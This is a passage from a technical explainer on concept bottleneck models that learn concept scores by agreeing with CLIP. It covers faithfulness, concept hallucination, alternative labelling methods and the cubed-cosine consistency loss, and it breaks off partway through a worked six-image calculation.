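# Concept bottleneck models trained to agree with CLIP: what the consistency loss guarantees and what it does not

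## What a concept bottleneck is and what CLIP supplies

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network, usually an image classifier, that bases its predictions on named, human-readable concepts. It computes a score for each item on a fixed list of concepts, such as "red belly" or "black wings", and computes the class from those scores alone. An ordinary classifier instead computes the class from a long list of numbers with no individual meaning. Researchers build CBMs so that a person can read the scores and dispute the model's grounds for identifying a species or grading an x-ray.

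Training the concept scores requires information about which images show which concepts. Early CBMs used labels from human annotators. Many later ones instead use similarity scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Whether the resulting concept scores mean what their names suggest depends on what agreement with CLIP guarantees.

### From image to concepts to class

A model that must tell northern cardinals from scarlet tanagers, which are red with black wings, might use the concepts "red belly", "black wings" and "crest". Given a photograph of a male cardinal, a red bird with a crest, a pretrained network called the backbone converts the image into a list of features. The concept layer converts the features into three concept scores, say 0.9 for "red belly", 0.1 for "black wings" and 0.8 for "crest". For each species, the final classifier, usually linear, multiplies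 each score by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 2, −1 and 3, the cardinal's total is 4.1. With weights of 2, 3 and −2, the tanager's total is 0.5, so the model predicts "cardinal".

The numbers are invented, but a real CBM does the same arithmetic, which also explains its prediction. The crest added 2.4 to the cardinal's total and subtracted 1.6 from the tanager's. The red belly added 1.8 to both, so it didn't help separate them.

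Written as a formula, the model is

prediction = classifier(concept layer(backbone(image))).

Notation varies between papers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as h∘π∘f, where f is the backbone, π the concept layer and h the final classifier. The backbone outputs d features, which the concept layer reduces to K concept scores, with K typically much smaller than d. Each of the K outputs is a concept unit and is named after one concept.

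This architecture guarantees that the prediction depends on the image only through the concept scores, but not that the unit named "crest" responds to crests. Swapping the names of two units would not change the model's predictions, so any link between a unit and its name has to come from training.

### Training with human labels

In 2009, before the term "concept bottleneck" was in use, systems for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes before making their final prediction. End-to-end neural networks then overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and adding a training term that pulls each unit towards the human label for its concept. The paper compares three ways of training the resulting model.

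- Independent training fits the concept units to the human labels and, separately, fits the final classifier to the true concept values, so that the classifier receives predicted scores only at test time.
- Sequential training fits the concept units first and then fits the classifier to the scores those units actually produce.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error, where the developer chooses λ.

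As λ shrinks towards zero, joint training turns into the training of an ordinary classifier. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

On a bird-recognition task with 200 species, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of test photographs, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%. A standard network that ignored the concepts misclassified 17.5%. Joint training closed most of the gap, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the model's freedom to adjust its version of the concepts where that helps with the species. The joint model also had the lowest average concept error on this task, 3.1% against 3.4% for the other two, although *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) describes joint training as best for the task and independent training as best for the concepts. On knee x-rays, the other task in the 2020 paper,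 the joint model's concept error was slightly higher than the others'.

The bird photographs come from CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which has been used to test CBMs ever since. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and took a vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as "belly colour", which has 15 choices. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the attributes on every photograph and marked the positions of 15 body parts.

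These labels are the closest thing the field has to true concept values for birds, but they are imperfect. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than species names. Koh and colleagues note that each label came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, so one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes shared by at least ten species, which left 112.

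The vote removes noise, but it also removes real variation within a species. A female cardinal is mostly brown, but she is given whichever labels the majority of cardinal photographs received. And because all birds of a species now share one set of labels, a network that recognised the species by any means could fill in all 112 attributes correctly, including those of parts hidden behind a branch. High concept accuracy on the voted labels is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network detects the attributes in the image. Caltech also warns on the dataset's web page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, a large general-purpose image collection, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test images. The warning also covers any network pretrained on Flickr images.

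Labeling at this scale also takes a lot of work. One answer for each of the 28 groups on each photograph adds up to about 330,000 answers, and this dataset is small by current standards. Asking the same 28 questions about ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would require nearly 36 million answers. If a developer later wants to add a concept, annotators have to go through every image again. Koh and colleagues listed the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of their design.

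### CLIP and the CLIP score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was built at OpenAI from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length. Both kinds of embedding are in the same space, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly.

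The comparison uses cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine reduces to the dot product u · v.

The encoders learned from 400 million image-text pairs gathered from the internet. Training took the pairs in batches of N = 32,768. For each batch the program computes the similarity sᵢⱼ of every image i with every text j, which makes a table of more than a billion entries. Only the N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. The training loss treats each row as a multiple-choice test, in which the model must pick the right text for image i out of all N texts:

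L(images) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ].

The learned temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right answer. A second term applies the same loss down the columns, where the task is to pick the right image for each text, and the full loss is the average of the two. Minimising it raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones, which is why the method is called contrastive.

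OpenAI's researchers first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur, in any order. Replacing that baseline's word prediction with matching images to captions made learning another four times more efficient. Matching is easier, and it also requires less of the encoders. To match a cardinal's photograph with "cardinal at the feeder after the snow", a model can use the species, the feeder or the snow, whichever best rules out the other 32,767 captions, and no term in the loss checks whether it has detected the bird's crest.

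Once trained, CLIP can classify pictures into categories it was never given labelled examples of. The user embeds the name or a description of each class and picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. This way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

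CLIP can score concepts the same way it scores classes. The CLIP score of the concept "a bird with a crest" on the cardinal's photograph is the cosine similarity between the phrase's embedding and the photograph's embedding. Computing this score for every training image gives a column of numbers, the CLIP target, that can replace a column of human labels. Adding a concept requires one more phrase and one more column. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hematologist who could create a concept set for her own task by writing down the cell features that matter to her.

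*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the hope that a large enough model trained on enough varied data will probably give a good answer when queried about a concept in words. That hope is reasonable given how well CLIP handles whole classes, but it extrapolates from "this is a cardinal" to "this bird has a crest". CLIP also replaces an annotator's yes-or-no label with a cosine similarity, which is a matter of degree and has no built-in threshold for counting the concept as present.

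### Using the scores directly or training units to match them

The most direct design uses CLIP scores as the bottleneck. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called LaBo. GPT-3 writes sentences about each class, an algorithm selects some of them as concepts, and CLIP scores every image against every selected sentence. Each concept score is the dot product of two CLIP embeddings, so only the linear classifier on top needs training.

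LaBo's results show that such a model can be nearly as accurate as a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings. With all training images available, LaBo classified 85.7% of test images correctly on average across 11 datasets, against 87.4% for the linear probe. With one training image per class, LaBo was more accurate, at 63.4% against 51.7%. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a closely related method in which the text encoder turns a word such as "stripes" into a direction in CLIP's embedding space, and the concept score measures how far an image's embedding lies along that direction.

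Both constructions use CLIP's image encoder as the backbone and must run it on every new image. A hospital or bird-survey project that already has a good classifier cannot convert it this way. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) aims to remove that restriction. Its label-free CBM starts from any backbone, such as a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, keeps it fixed, and trains a new layer of concept units on its features. The consistency loss falls as each unit's scores across the training images agree more closely with the CLIP target for its concept. The finished model consists of the backbone, the concept units and a sparse linear classifier, so it runs without CLIP. On CUB, the method reached 74.3% accuracy without using the 312 attribute names or their labels, compared with 76.7% for the standard network.

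LaBo and label-free CBMs can fail in different places. LaBo uses the CLIP score as its concept score, so if CLIP scores crests badly, the model does too. A label-free CBM is trained to agree with CLIP, but the agreement can be partial. An auditor therefore has two things to check, whether CLIP's score matches the real crest and whether the unit's score matches CLIP's. A unit can follow CLIP closely and reproduce its mistakes, or it may fail to follow CLIP because the backbone's features carry too little information about crests.

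### Three questions behind the word "faithful"

Suppose that a label-free CBM, built from an existing bird classifier, labels the photograph "cardinal" and lists the crest as the main reason. Moreau and colleagues adopt a common definition of faithfulness, "how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Asking whether the cardinal explanation is faithful can mean at least three different questions, and papers that use the word often address different ones.

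Concept validity is whether the unit named "crest" tracks crests, and this is what Schmalwasser and colleagues mean by faithfulness. They define a concept layer as faithful if it minimises the expected discrepancy between its scores and the true concept values, over the kind of images that the model will face in its task. The "crest" score is therefore compared with the bird's actual crest, and CLIP's score is not part of the definition. A project without concept labels lacks these true values.

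A "crest" unit could score high on every crested bird and low on every other, while its exact value still varied with the species or with the snow in the background. A classifier trained on such scores can exploit that variation, so that it uses the score for more than the presence of a crest. This problem is known as leakage. The explanation "it is a cardinal because of the crest" would then be incomplete, even though the unit detects crests well. Moreau and colleagues count both accurate detection and freedom from leakage as conditions of faithfulness. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat them separately and point out that the failures they study persist even without leakage.

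A CBM's explanation may not hold for the classifier the project started with. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, study methods that explain an existing network, and they count an explanation as completely faithful if one can recompute the network's outputs from it on every input. They set CBMs aside as models "meant to replace the original black-box model". That is reasonable if the CBM is deployed in place of the old classifier, since the concept scores and weights are the new model's own computation. But Oikarinen and colleagues present their method as a way to transform any neural network into an interpretable one, so the result can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the original network. The two models share a backbone, but the concept layer and the final classifier are new. Even if both models classify a bird as a cardinal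 and the CBM's explanation cites its crest, the old classifier may have relied on its beak.

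## Choosing the concepts and checking CLIP's scores for them

To have a unit called "crest", a label-free CBM needs "crest" in its list of concepts and CLIP scores for it that are good enough to replace human labels. Oikarinen and colleagues use a language model to propose concepts and rely mostly on CLIP itself to check the scores.

### Writing the list with a language model

For every class in the dataset, they ask GPT-3 for three things:

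- the most important features for recognising the class
- the things most commonly seen around it
- its superclasses, meaning the broader categories it belongs to

Each prompt contains two worked examples, which stay the same for every dataset. Each prompt is run twice and the answers are pooled. The list for "scuba diver", for instance, includes a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank.

The second prompt deliberately asks for context. It can add "a road" to the list for cars, and a model may then recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. This concept is legitimate as long as the reader of the explanation realises that it describes the surroundings. Only the first prompt was used for the bird species of CUB.

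GPT-3 can also supply concepts for classes that older resources don't cover. When the same team built the list from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, the CUB model's accuracy fell to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has no useful entries for classes such as the groove-billed ani. But GPT-3's answers vary from run to run. For ImageNet, the first run produced a final list of 4,523 concepts and the second 4,380. Accuracy was nearly the same (71.89% against 71.95%), but the two models' explanations of the same photographs used partly different concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues concede that GPT-3 can miss important concepts and suggest pairing it with a human expert.

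### Filtering the list

The raw list is long and repetitive, so four filters shorten it before training. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts before filtering.

1. The length filter deletes any concept longer than 30 characters, because short phrases are easier to display and understand. It removed three, including "white spots on the fur (in some cases)".
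2. The class-name filter deletes any concept whose text embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the name of a class. Without it, the model could explain that a picture shows a cat because it shows a cat. The similarity combines CLIP's text encoder with a second encoder trained on sentences. This filter removed ten concepts, among them "a horse" and, because of its closeness to "dog", "animal".
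3. The duplicate filter uses the same similarity and deletes a concept that scores above 0.9 with one already on the list. Duplicates waste computation and clutter explanations. It removed another ten, such as "the ocean", since the list already had "the sea".
4. The response filter averages a concept's five highest CLIP scores over the training images and deletes the concept if the average is too low. The reasoning is that a unit can't learn a concept that the images never show. The cut-off is 0.25 for CIFAR-10, 0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for ImageNet. It removed seven.

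That left 147 concepts. After training, a fifth filter dropped units that followed their CLIP targets poorly, which reduced the total to 142.

The filters improve the model's explanations but not its accuracy, which was 86.26% with all of them and 86.56% with none. In the unfiltered model, the three concepts with the largest weights for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car".

The response filter is the only filter that uses the images before training, and it relies on CLIP to do so. It deleted seven concepts for CIFAR-10, including "legs" and "long legs", although the dataset is full of horses, deer, dogs and cats. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to such low-resolution images, so a weak response doesn't show that a concept is missing. Concepts that no image can show may also pass the filter. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that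 label-free CBMs have used "loud music" and "location" as concepts.

### Measuring whether a list suits the images

Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy measure for comparing candidate concept lists before training anything. A suitable list should produce a few strong responses to each image, while an irrelevant one should produce weak responses of about the same strength across all its concepts.

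For one image, take the similarity score of every concept, subtract the mean μ over the training data and divide by the standard deviation σ. Keep the 100 highest results c₁, …, c₁₀₀ and turn them into shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ).

The entropy is then

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

averaged over all images. It is zero if one concept takes the whole share and reaches its maximum, ln 100 ≈ 4.61, if all 100 concepts have equal shares. Raising e to the power H gives a rough count of how many concepts the response is spread over.

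Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with two control lists, one of terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law and one of random letter strings. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the entropy was 3.66 for the relevant concepts, 4.50 for the Roman-law terms and 4.57 for the random strings. These entropies correspond to rough counts of 39, 90 and 96 concepts. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the human-chosen bird attributes had an entropy of 4.31 (about 74 concepts) and the Roman-law terms 4.49 (about 89).

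These results come from SAIL, a vision-language model that Tapli and colleagues used instead of CLIP because its similarity scores are more spread out. With CLIP, the relevant concepts and the Roman-law terms are practically tied on ImageNet100, at 4.479 and 4.480. On CUB, the Roman-law terms get a better value than the bird attributes, 4.422 against 4.456. Only the random strings are clearly worse, at about 4.55 on both datasets. Tapli and colleagues write that the measure clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists for every model they tried, but the CLIP figures contradict this. The measure is therefore not a reliable way to detect irrelevant concepts, such as Roman-law terms in a bird classifier, when building a label-free CBM on CLIP.

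They also tried using the measure to clean up a concept list. They mixed three CUB attributes with every random string, then removed concepts to lower the entropy. According to the paper, 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts blindly. Since a quarter of the list was random strings, blind removal should give about 25%, so it is unclear what these percentages count.

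Even when the measure works for a model, low entropy only means that the responses are concentrated, not that they are correct. If a model gave every red bird its top score for "blue belly", the entropy would still be low.

### Testing whether the score follows the concept

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, test single concepts within a class. They choose a class, a concept strongly associated with it and a second class that lacks the concept. In one CUB example, these are the herring gull, "black wingtips" and the worm-eating warbler. They compare CLIP's average score for "black wingtips" across photographs of gulls with the wingtips in view, gulls with the wingtips not in view, and warblers.

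They ran ten such combinations on CUB, ten on ImageNet and nine on MonuMAI. MonuMAI is a collection of 908 photographs of monuments, with architectural styles as classes and elements such as pointed arches as concepts. For each combination, they drew the images at random ten times. The scores below are apparently cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of cases in which images without the concept scored higher on average than images of the same class with it.

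| Dataset | Class with concept | Same class without it | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| MonuMAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On CUB, changing the species lowers the average score by 2.88 points, while removing the concept raises it by 0.03. If CLIP detected wingtips, the first column would be well above the second, and the second would be close to the third, but the table shows nearly the reverse. A coin toss would give a failure rate of 50%. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this behavior concept hallucination.

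The test has some weaknesses. For CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO sorted the photographs by whether they show the concept. When it missed the wingtips in a photograph, that photograph went into the set without the concept, which brings the two averages closer together. The images without the concept also include more close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues think this raises those images' scores. For ImageNet, however, they used existing part annotations instead of the detector, and the failure rate was still 40%. The set-up may explain some of the failures, but probably not all of them.

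Comparing images within a class matters because a test that pools all species can make CLIP look much better than it is. Suppose CLIP gives every cardinal a high score for "crest" and every tanager a low one, whatever the photograph shows. Across the two species, the scores would match almost perfectly whether a crest is visible. They would also separate the species well, which is how a model with poor concept scores can still classify well. To find out whether the score tracks the crest itself, a developer can compare the scores of ordinary cardinal photographs with those of photographs in which a branch or the edge of the frame hides the crest. A few dozen pictures per concept may be enough for a first impression.

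### Why CLIP responds to the class and the context

CLIP makes these errors largely because its matching task never requires it to detect a crest. Captions usually name the subject but not its parts, so CLIP learns to associate the word "crest" with crested birds and the gardens and branches where they tend to appear. Kazmierczak and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such errors to images containing far more information than their captions.

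Developers make this problem worse by using GPT-3 to list features typical of each class, so a concept and its class appear together in almost every training image. CLIP can then produce plausible scores for the concept by recognising only the class.

CLIP also has trouble assigning properties to the right parts. In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that on CUB, CLIP tends to spread a bird's main colour over the whole body. For one orange-and-black bird, CLIP's highest-scoring concepts include an orange bill, an orange forehead and an orange wing. After they corrected the model with human labels, "black wing" appeared near the top instead. Such mistakes are especially damaging for bird identification, since the scarlet tanager, for example, differs from other red birds in the colour of its wings.

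### Comparing machine-made labels with expert ones

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues measured how often models' concept labels are wrong overall. They gave the concept lists of existing datasets to CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and compared the models' answers with the datasets' own labels. The table gives precision (the share of a model's positive labels that are correct), then recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

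| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models do badly on Shapes3d, which consists of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. The models must have been trained on plenty of colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the images is to blame. If so, a model's performance on everyday photographs is a poor guide to its performance on x-rays or microscope slides. No model is best on every dataset, and CLIP's labels are mediocre both on birds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with labels such as "eyeglasses". A bigger labelling model might do better, but Debole and colleagues didn't test one.

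### Replacing CLIP with an object detector

Grounding DINO's results on CUB suggest using it in place of CLIP, as Srivastava and colleagues do in VLG-CBM. They take the candidate concepts from a language model, as in the label-free CBM. In each training image, the detector draws a box around every concept it finds and gives the box a confidence value. The image gets the label 1 for a concept if the confidence exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They remove concepts that the detector never finds, which should eliminate "loud music". The boxes also provide extra training data, since a crop around a beak shows the beak without its usual surroundings.

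This takes computing time but no human labelling. The resulting models classify well even when limited to a few concepts. VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB with an average of five concepts per species, compared with 53.5% for a label-free CBM under the same limit.

However, the labels still depend partly on the image's class, because the detector looks only for concepts that the language model listed for that class. If "black wings" isn't on the list for cardinals, every cardinal photograph gets a 0 for it, whether or not the wings are black. Labels can vary within a class according to what is visible, which is an improvement on CLIP, but the language model's lists fix many of the differences between classes in advance.

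This procedure may also have inflated the detector's 97% precision on CUB. If Debole and colleagues kept VLG-CBM's way of prompting, the detector only had to look for attributes that the majority vote within each species had made correct by definition. On Shapes3d and CelebA, which have two classes each, the class would reveal much less about the attributes, and the detector's precision is 18% and 56% respectively. But LLaVA, which answered a question about every concept, also reached 92% on CUB, so the procedure probably doesn't fully explain the detector's high precision there.

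### Separating the object from its context inside CLIP

Kazmierczak and colleagues keep CLIP and try to discard the part of its score that comes from the context. Their method, CHILI, applies to versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. Such an encoder cuts the image into patches and processes them in layers, each of which contains several attention heads that pass information between patches. The image embedding is a sum of contributions, so the CLIP score for a text T can be split up as well:

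S(image, T) = Σ A(i, h, l) + ε,

where A(i, h, l) is the contribution from patch i through head h in layer l, and ε collects the contributions that don't come through attention heads.

CHILI first smooths each head's map of contributions, because transformers tend to store global information in a few arbitrary patches. It then compares the map with the true outline of the concept on a set of training images. The overlap (IoU) is the area that the two have in common divided by the area that they cover together. Each head gets the weight

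w = average of 1 − exp(−α · IoU),

where α is a setting that controls how quickly the weight grows with the overlap. The share w of the head's contribution counts as "object" and the rest as "context". The new concept score adds up only the object shares.

CHILI doesn't require retraining CLIP, but someone has to supply an outline for each training image. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how well the scores distinguish images with the concept from images without it inside one class. They used the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. CHILI raised the AUC modestly, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonuMAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB, a bird dataset where the scores are still close to chance. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each dataset. They acknowledge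 that the separation is incomplete, partly because it assumes that each head has a single function.

### Adding a few human labels

The other remedies use human concept labels, but for only a fraction of the images. Selvaraj and colleagues add a small trainable layer whose output corrects CLIP's concept scores. They train it together with the final classifier, using three loss terms. The first pulls the scores towards the human labels where they exist, and the second rewards correct class predictions. The third, a contrastive term, makes concept scores similar for images of the same class and dissimilar for images of different classes. This way, the few human labels also influence the images without them.

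On CUB, concept accuracy rose from 24.4% to 63.5% with nine labelled photographs per species, or 30% of the training labels. Random guessing would get half of all yes-or-no labels right, so the starting figure is oddly low and the improvement is more informative than the absolute numbers. On AwA2, a dataset of animals with attributes such as "furry", concept accuracy rose from 49.0% to 81.1% with ten labelled images per class (1.4% of the labels). For white blood cells, accuracy on the attributes rose from 42.6% to 64.2%, but this required half of the labels.

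As a side effect, the contrastive term trains the model to give a cardinal with a hidden crest the same scores as one with a visible crest, because both are cardinals. CLIP already tends to make this mistake. The method may correct which concepts go with which species and still fail the within-class test, which Selvaraj and colleagues didn't run.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels differently and drops CLIP's text encoder. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the concept in a new image from labelled images with similar embeddings. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so annotators can focus on the concepts whose predictions are most uncertain. The method works with image embeddings from either CLIP or DINO, a model trained without text.

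It was tested with 340 annotated images per dataset. The table gives the concept F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect predictions.

| Method | Shapes3d | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo (CLIP scores used directly) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 labelled images | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
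| Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian process on DINO, 340 labelled images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary CBM, all images labelled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The detector outperforms CLIP only on CUB. The 340 labelled images help on all four datasets, and on skin lesions they improve the concept scores from nearly useless to as good as those of a fully labelled CBM. Oikarinen and colleagues had advised against using their label-free method for specialised medical data when labels are available.

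LaBo and the Gaussian process on CLIP both start from CLIP's image embeddings, so the embeddings must contain much of the information about the concepts, and comparing them with a phrase fails to extract it. The CUB result alone wouldn't prove this, because all birds of a species share their labels. Shapes3d is better evidence because colour, shape and background vary from image to image, and the F1 score still rises from 0.56 with LaBo to 0.91 with the Gaussian process.

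On CUB, 340 photographs are 7% of the training set, and labelling them fully would take about 38,000 yes-or-no answers. The method also has to run CLIP or DINO on every new image, which the label-free CBM was designed to avoid. Debole and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid this by using the Gaussian process's predictions as targets for a separate concept layer, much as the label-free CBM uses CLIP's scores.

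## Training concept units to agree with CLIP

After settling the list of concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues train one unit per concept so that its scores rise and fall with the concept's CLIP target. To measure this agreement, they adapted a similarity measure from CLIP-Dissect, a method for finding what the neurons of an existing network respond to.

### Naming neurons with CLIP-Dissect

The neurons of an ordinary network have no names. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, find names for them in three steps.

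1. They choose a set of images and a list of candidate words, and compute the CLIP score of every image with every word. The result is a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. They run the network on the same images and record how strongly the neuron responds to each, which gives one more column.
3. They compare the neuron's column with each word's column and name the neuron after the most similar one.

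The images don't need labels. Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each neuron represents one class, so its correct name is known. The method chose each neuron's name from the 1,000 class names. Its accuracy depended heavily on the similarity measure in the third step and on the images.

| Similarity measure | Correct names, ImageNet images | Correct names, CIFAR-100 images |
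|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 15.9% | 8.5% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 46.2% |
| Cubed cosine | 87.4% | 31.0% |

SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images to which the neuron responds most. It favours words that, according to CLIP, probably describe all of these images and don't fit other neurons' top images equally well. It names neurons best, but it can't serve as a training loss because it depends on how the images rank. A tiny change in a unit's weights usually doesn't change the ranking, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Oikarinen and colleagues designed the cubed cosine as a substitute that changes smoothly with the weights.

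Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the plain cosine fails because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. A simpler cause may also contribute, which is that CLIP scores are typically positive and close together, so the plain cosine between any two columns is high. Suppose one word scores 0.28 on the first of six images and 0.20 on the rest, while another scores 0.28 on the second image and 0.20 on the rest. The plain cosine of the two columns is 0.98, although they peak on different images. Subtracting each column's mean first lowers it to −0.20. The cubed cosine includes this subtraction, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the cubing.

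CLIP-Dissect gave the name "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. In such cases, the CLIP columns for the two words, such as "stripes" and "zebra", are so similar that units trained on them would also end up similar, despite their different names.

The method can also name a neuron correctly when none of the images contain its concept. Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of birds, it found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the neuron for the little blue heron partly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is impressive for a naming method, but it also means that a concept unit's close agreement with CLIP isn't evidence that any training image shows the concept.

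### The loss, step by step

The label-free CBM starts with a fixed word and adjusts a neuron to fit it, whereas CLIP-Dissect leaves the neuron unchanged and searches for the word that fits.

**The matrix of CLIP scores.** For N training images and M concepts, the program computes

Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ),

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, xᵢ is an image and tⱼ a concept. Column j of P is the CLIP target of concept j. Computing P and the backbone's features takes most of the running time, but the program does it only once and stores the results.

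**The concept layer.** The layer is a matrix W with one row of weights per concept. The score of concept j on image i is a weighted sum of the backbone's features,

qᵢⱼ = wⱼ · f(xᵢ).

The weights start out random. Unit j's scores over all N images form a column qⱼ, which the loss compares with column j of P.

The program standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 2 then means two standard deviations above the concept's average, for both the unit and CLIP. The plain cosine between the standardised columns, q̄ⱼ and P̄ⱼ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

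The measure cubes each standardised value, so 2 becomes 8, 0.5 becomes 0.125 and −2 becomes −8. This is meant to make it more sensitive to images with high scores.

**Cosine similarity.** The agreement between unit j and its target is

sim(tⱼ, qⱼ) = (q̄ⱼ³ · P̄ⱼ³) / (‖q̄ⱼ³‖ ‖P̄ⱼ³‖).

**The sum over concepts.** The loss adds up the similarities and reverses the sign, so that lowering the loss raises the agreement:

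L(W) = −Σⱼ sim(tⱼ, qⱼ).

Adam, a standard optimiser, adjusts W on the training images. Training stops when the similarity on a separate set of validation images begins to fall, because after that the units would mostly learn peculiarities of the training images.

Cubing gives much more weight to extreme scores. If a concept's scores follow a bell curve, about 5% of the images lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. These images account for 26% of the squared length of the standardised column before cubing and 78% after. Half of them have unusually low scores, which cubing emphasises as much as the high ones, so a "crest" unit also learns a lot from the images with the lowest CLIP scores for "crest".

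Each term of the sum involves only one row of W, so the units train independently, except that they all stop at the same point. If CLIP gives "crest" and "red belly" nearly the same scores across the photographs, no term in the loss penalizes the two units for being similar.

### A worked example with six images

Suppose there are six photographs. The CLIP target for "crest" is high only on image 1, but a unit responds equally to images 1 and 2.

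| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Images 3 to 6, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Target, standardised | 2.236 | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| Target, cubed | 11.180 | −0.089 | −0.089 |
| Unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit, standardised | 1.414 | 1.414 | −0.707 |
| Unit, cubed | 2.828 | 2.828 | −0.354 |

The target's mean is 1/6 and its standard deviation is 0.3727, so its value on image 1 becomes (1 − 1/6) / 0.3727 = 2.236. Multiplying the two cubed rows image by image and adding up gives

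11.180 × 2.828 − 0.089 × 2.828 + 4 × (0.089 × 0.354) ≈ 31.62 − 0.25 + 0.13 = 31.50.

The cubed columns have lengths of 11.182 and 4.062, so the similarity is

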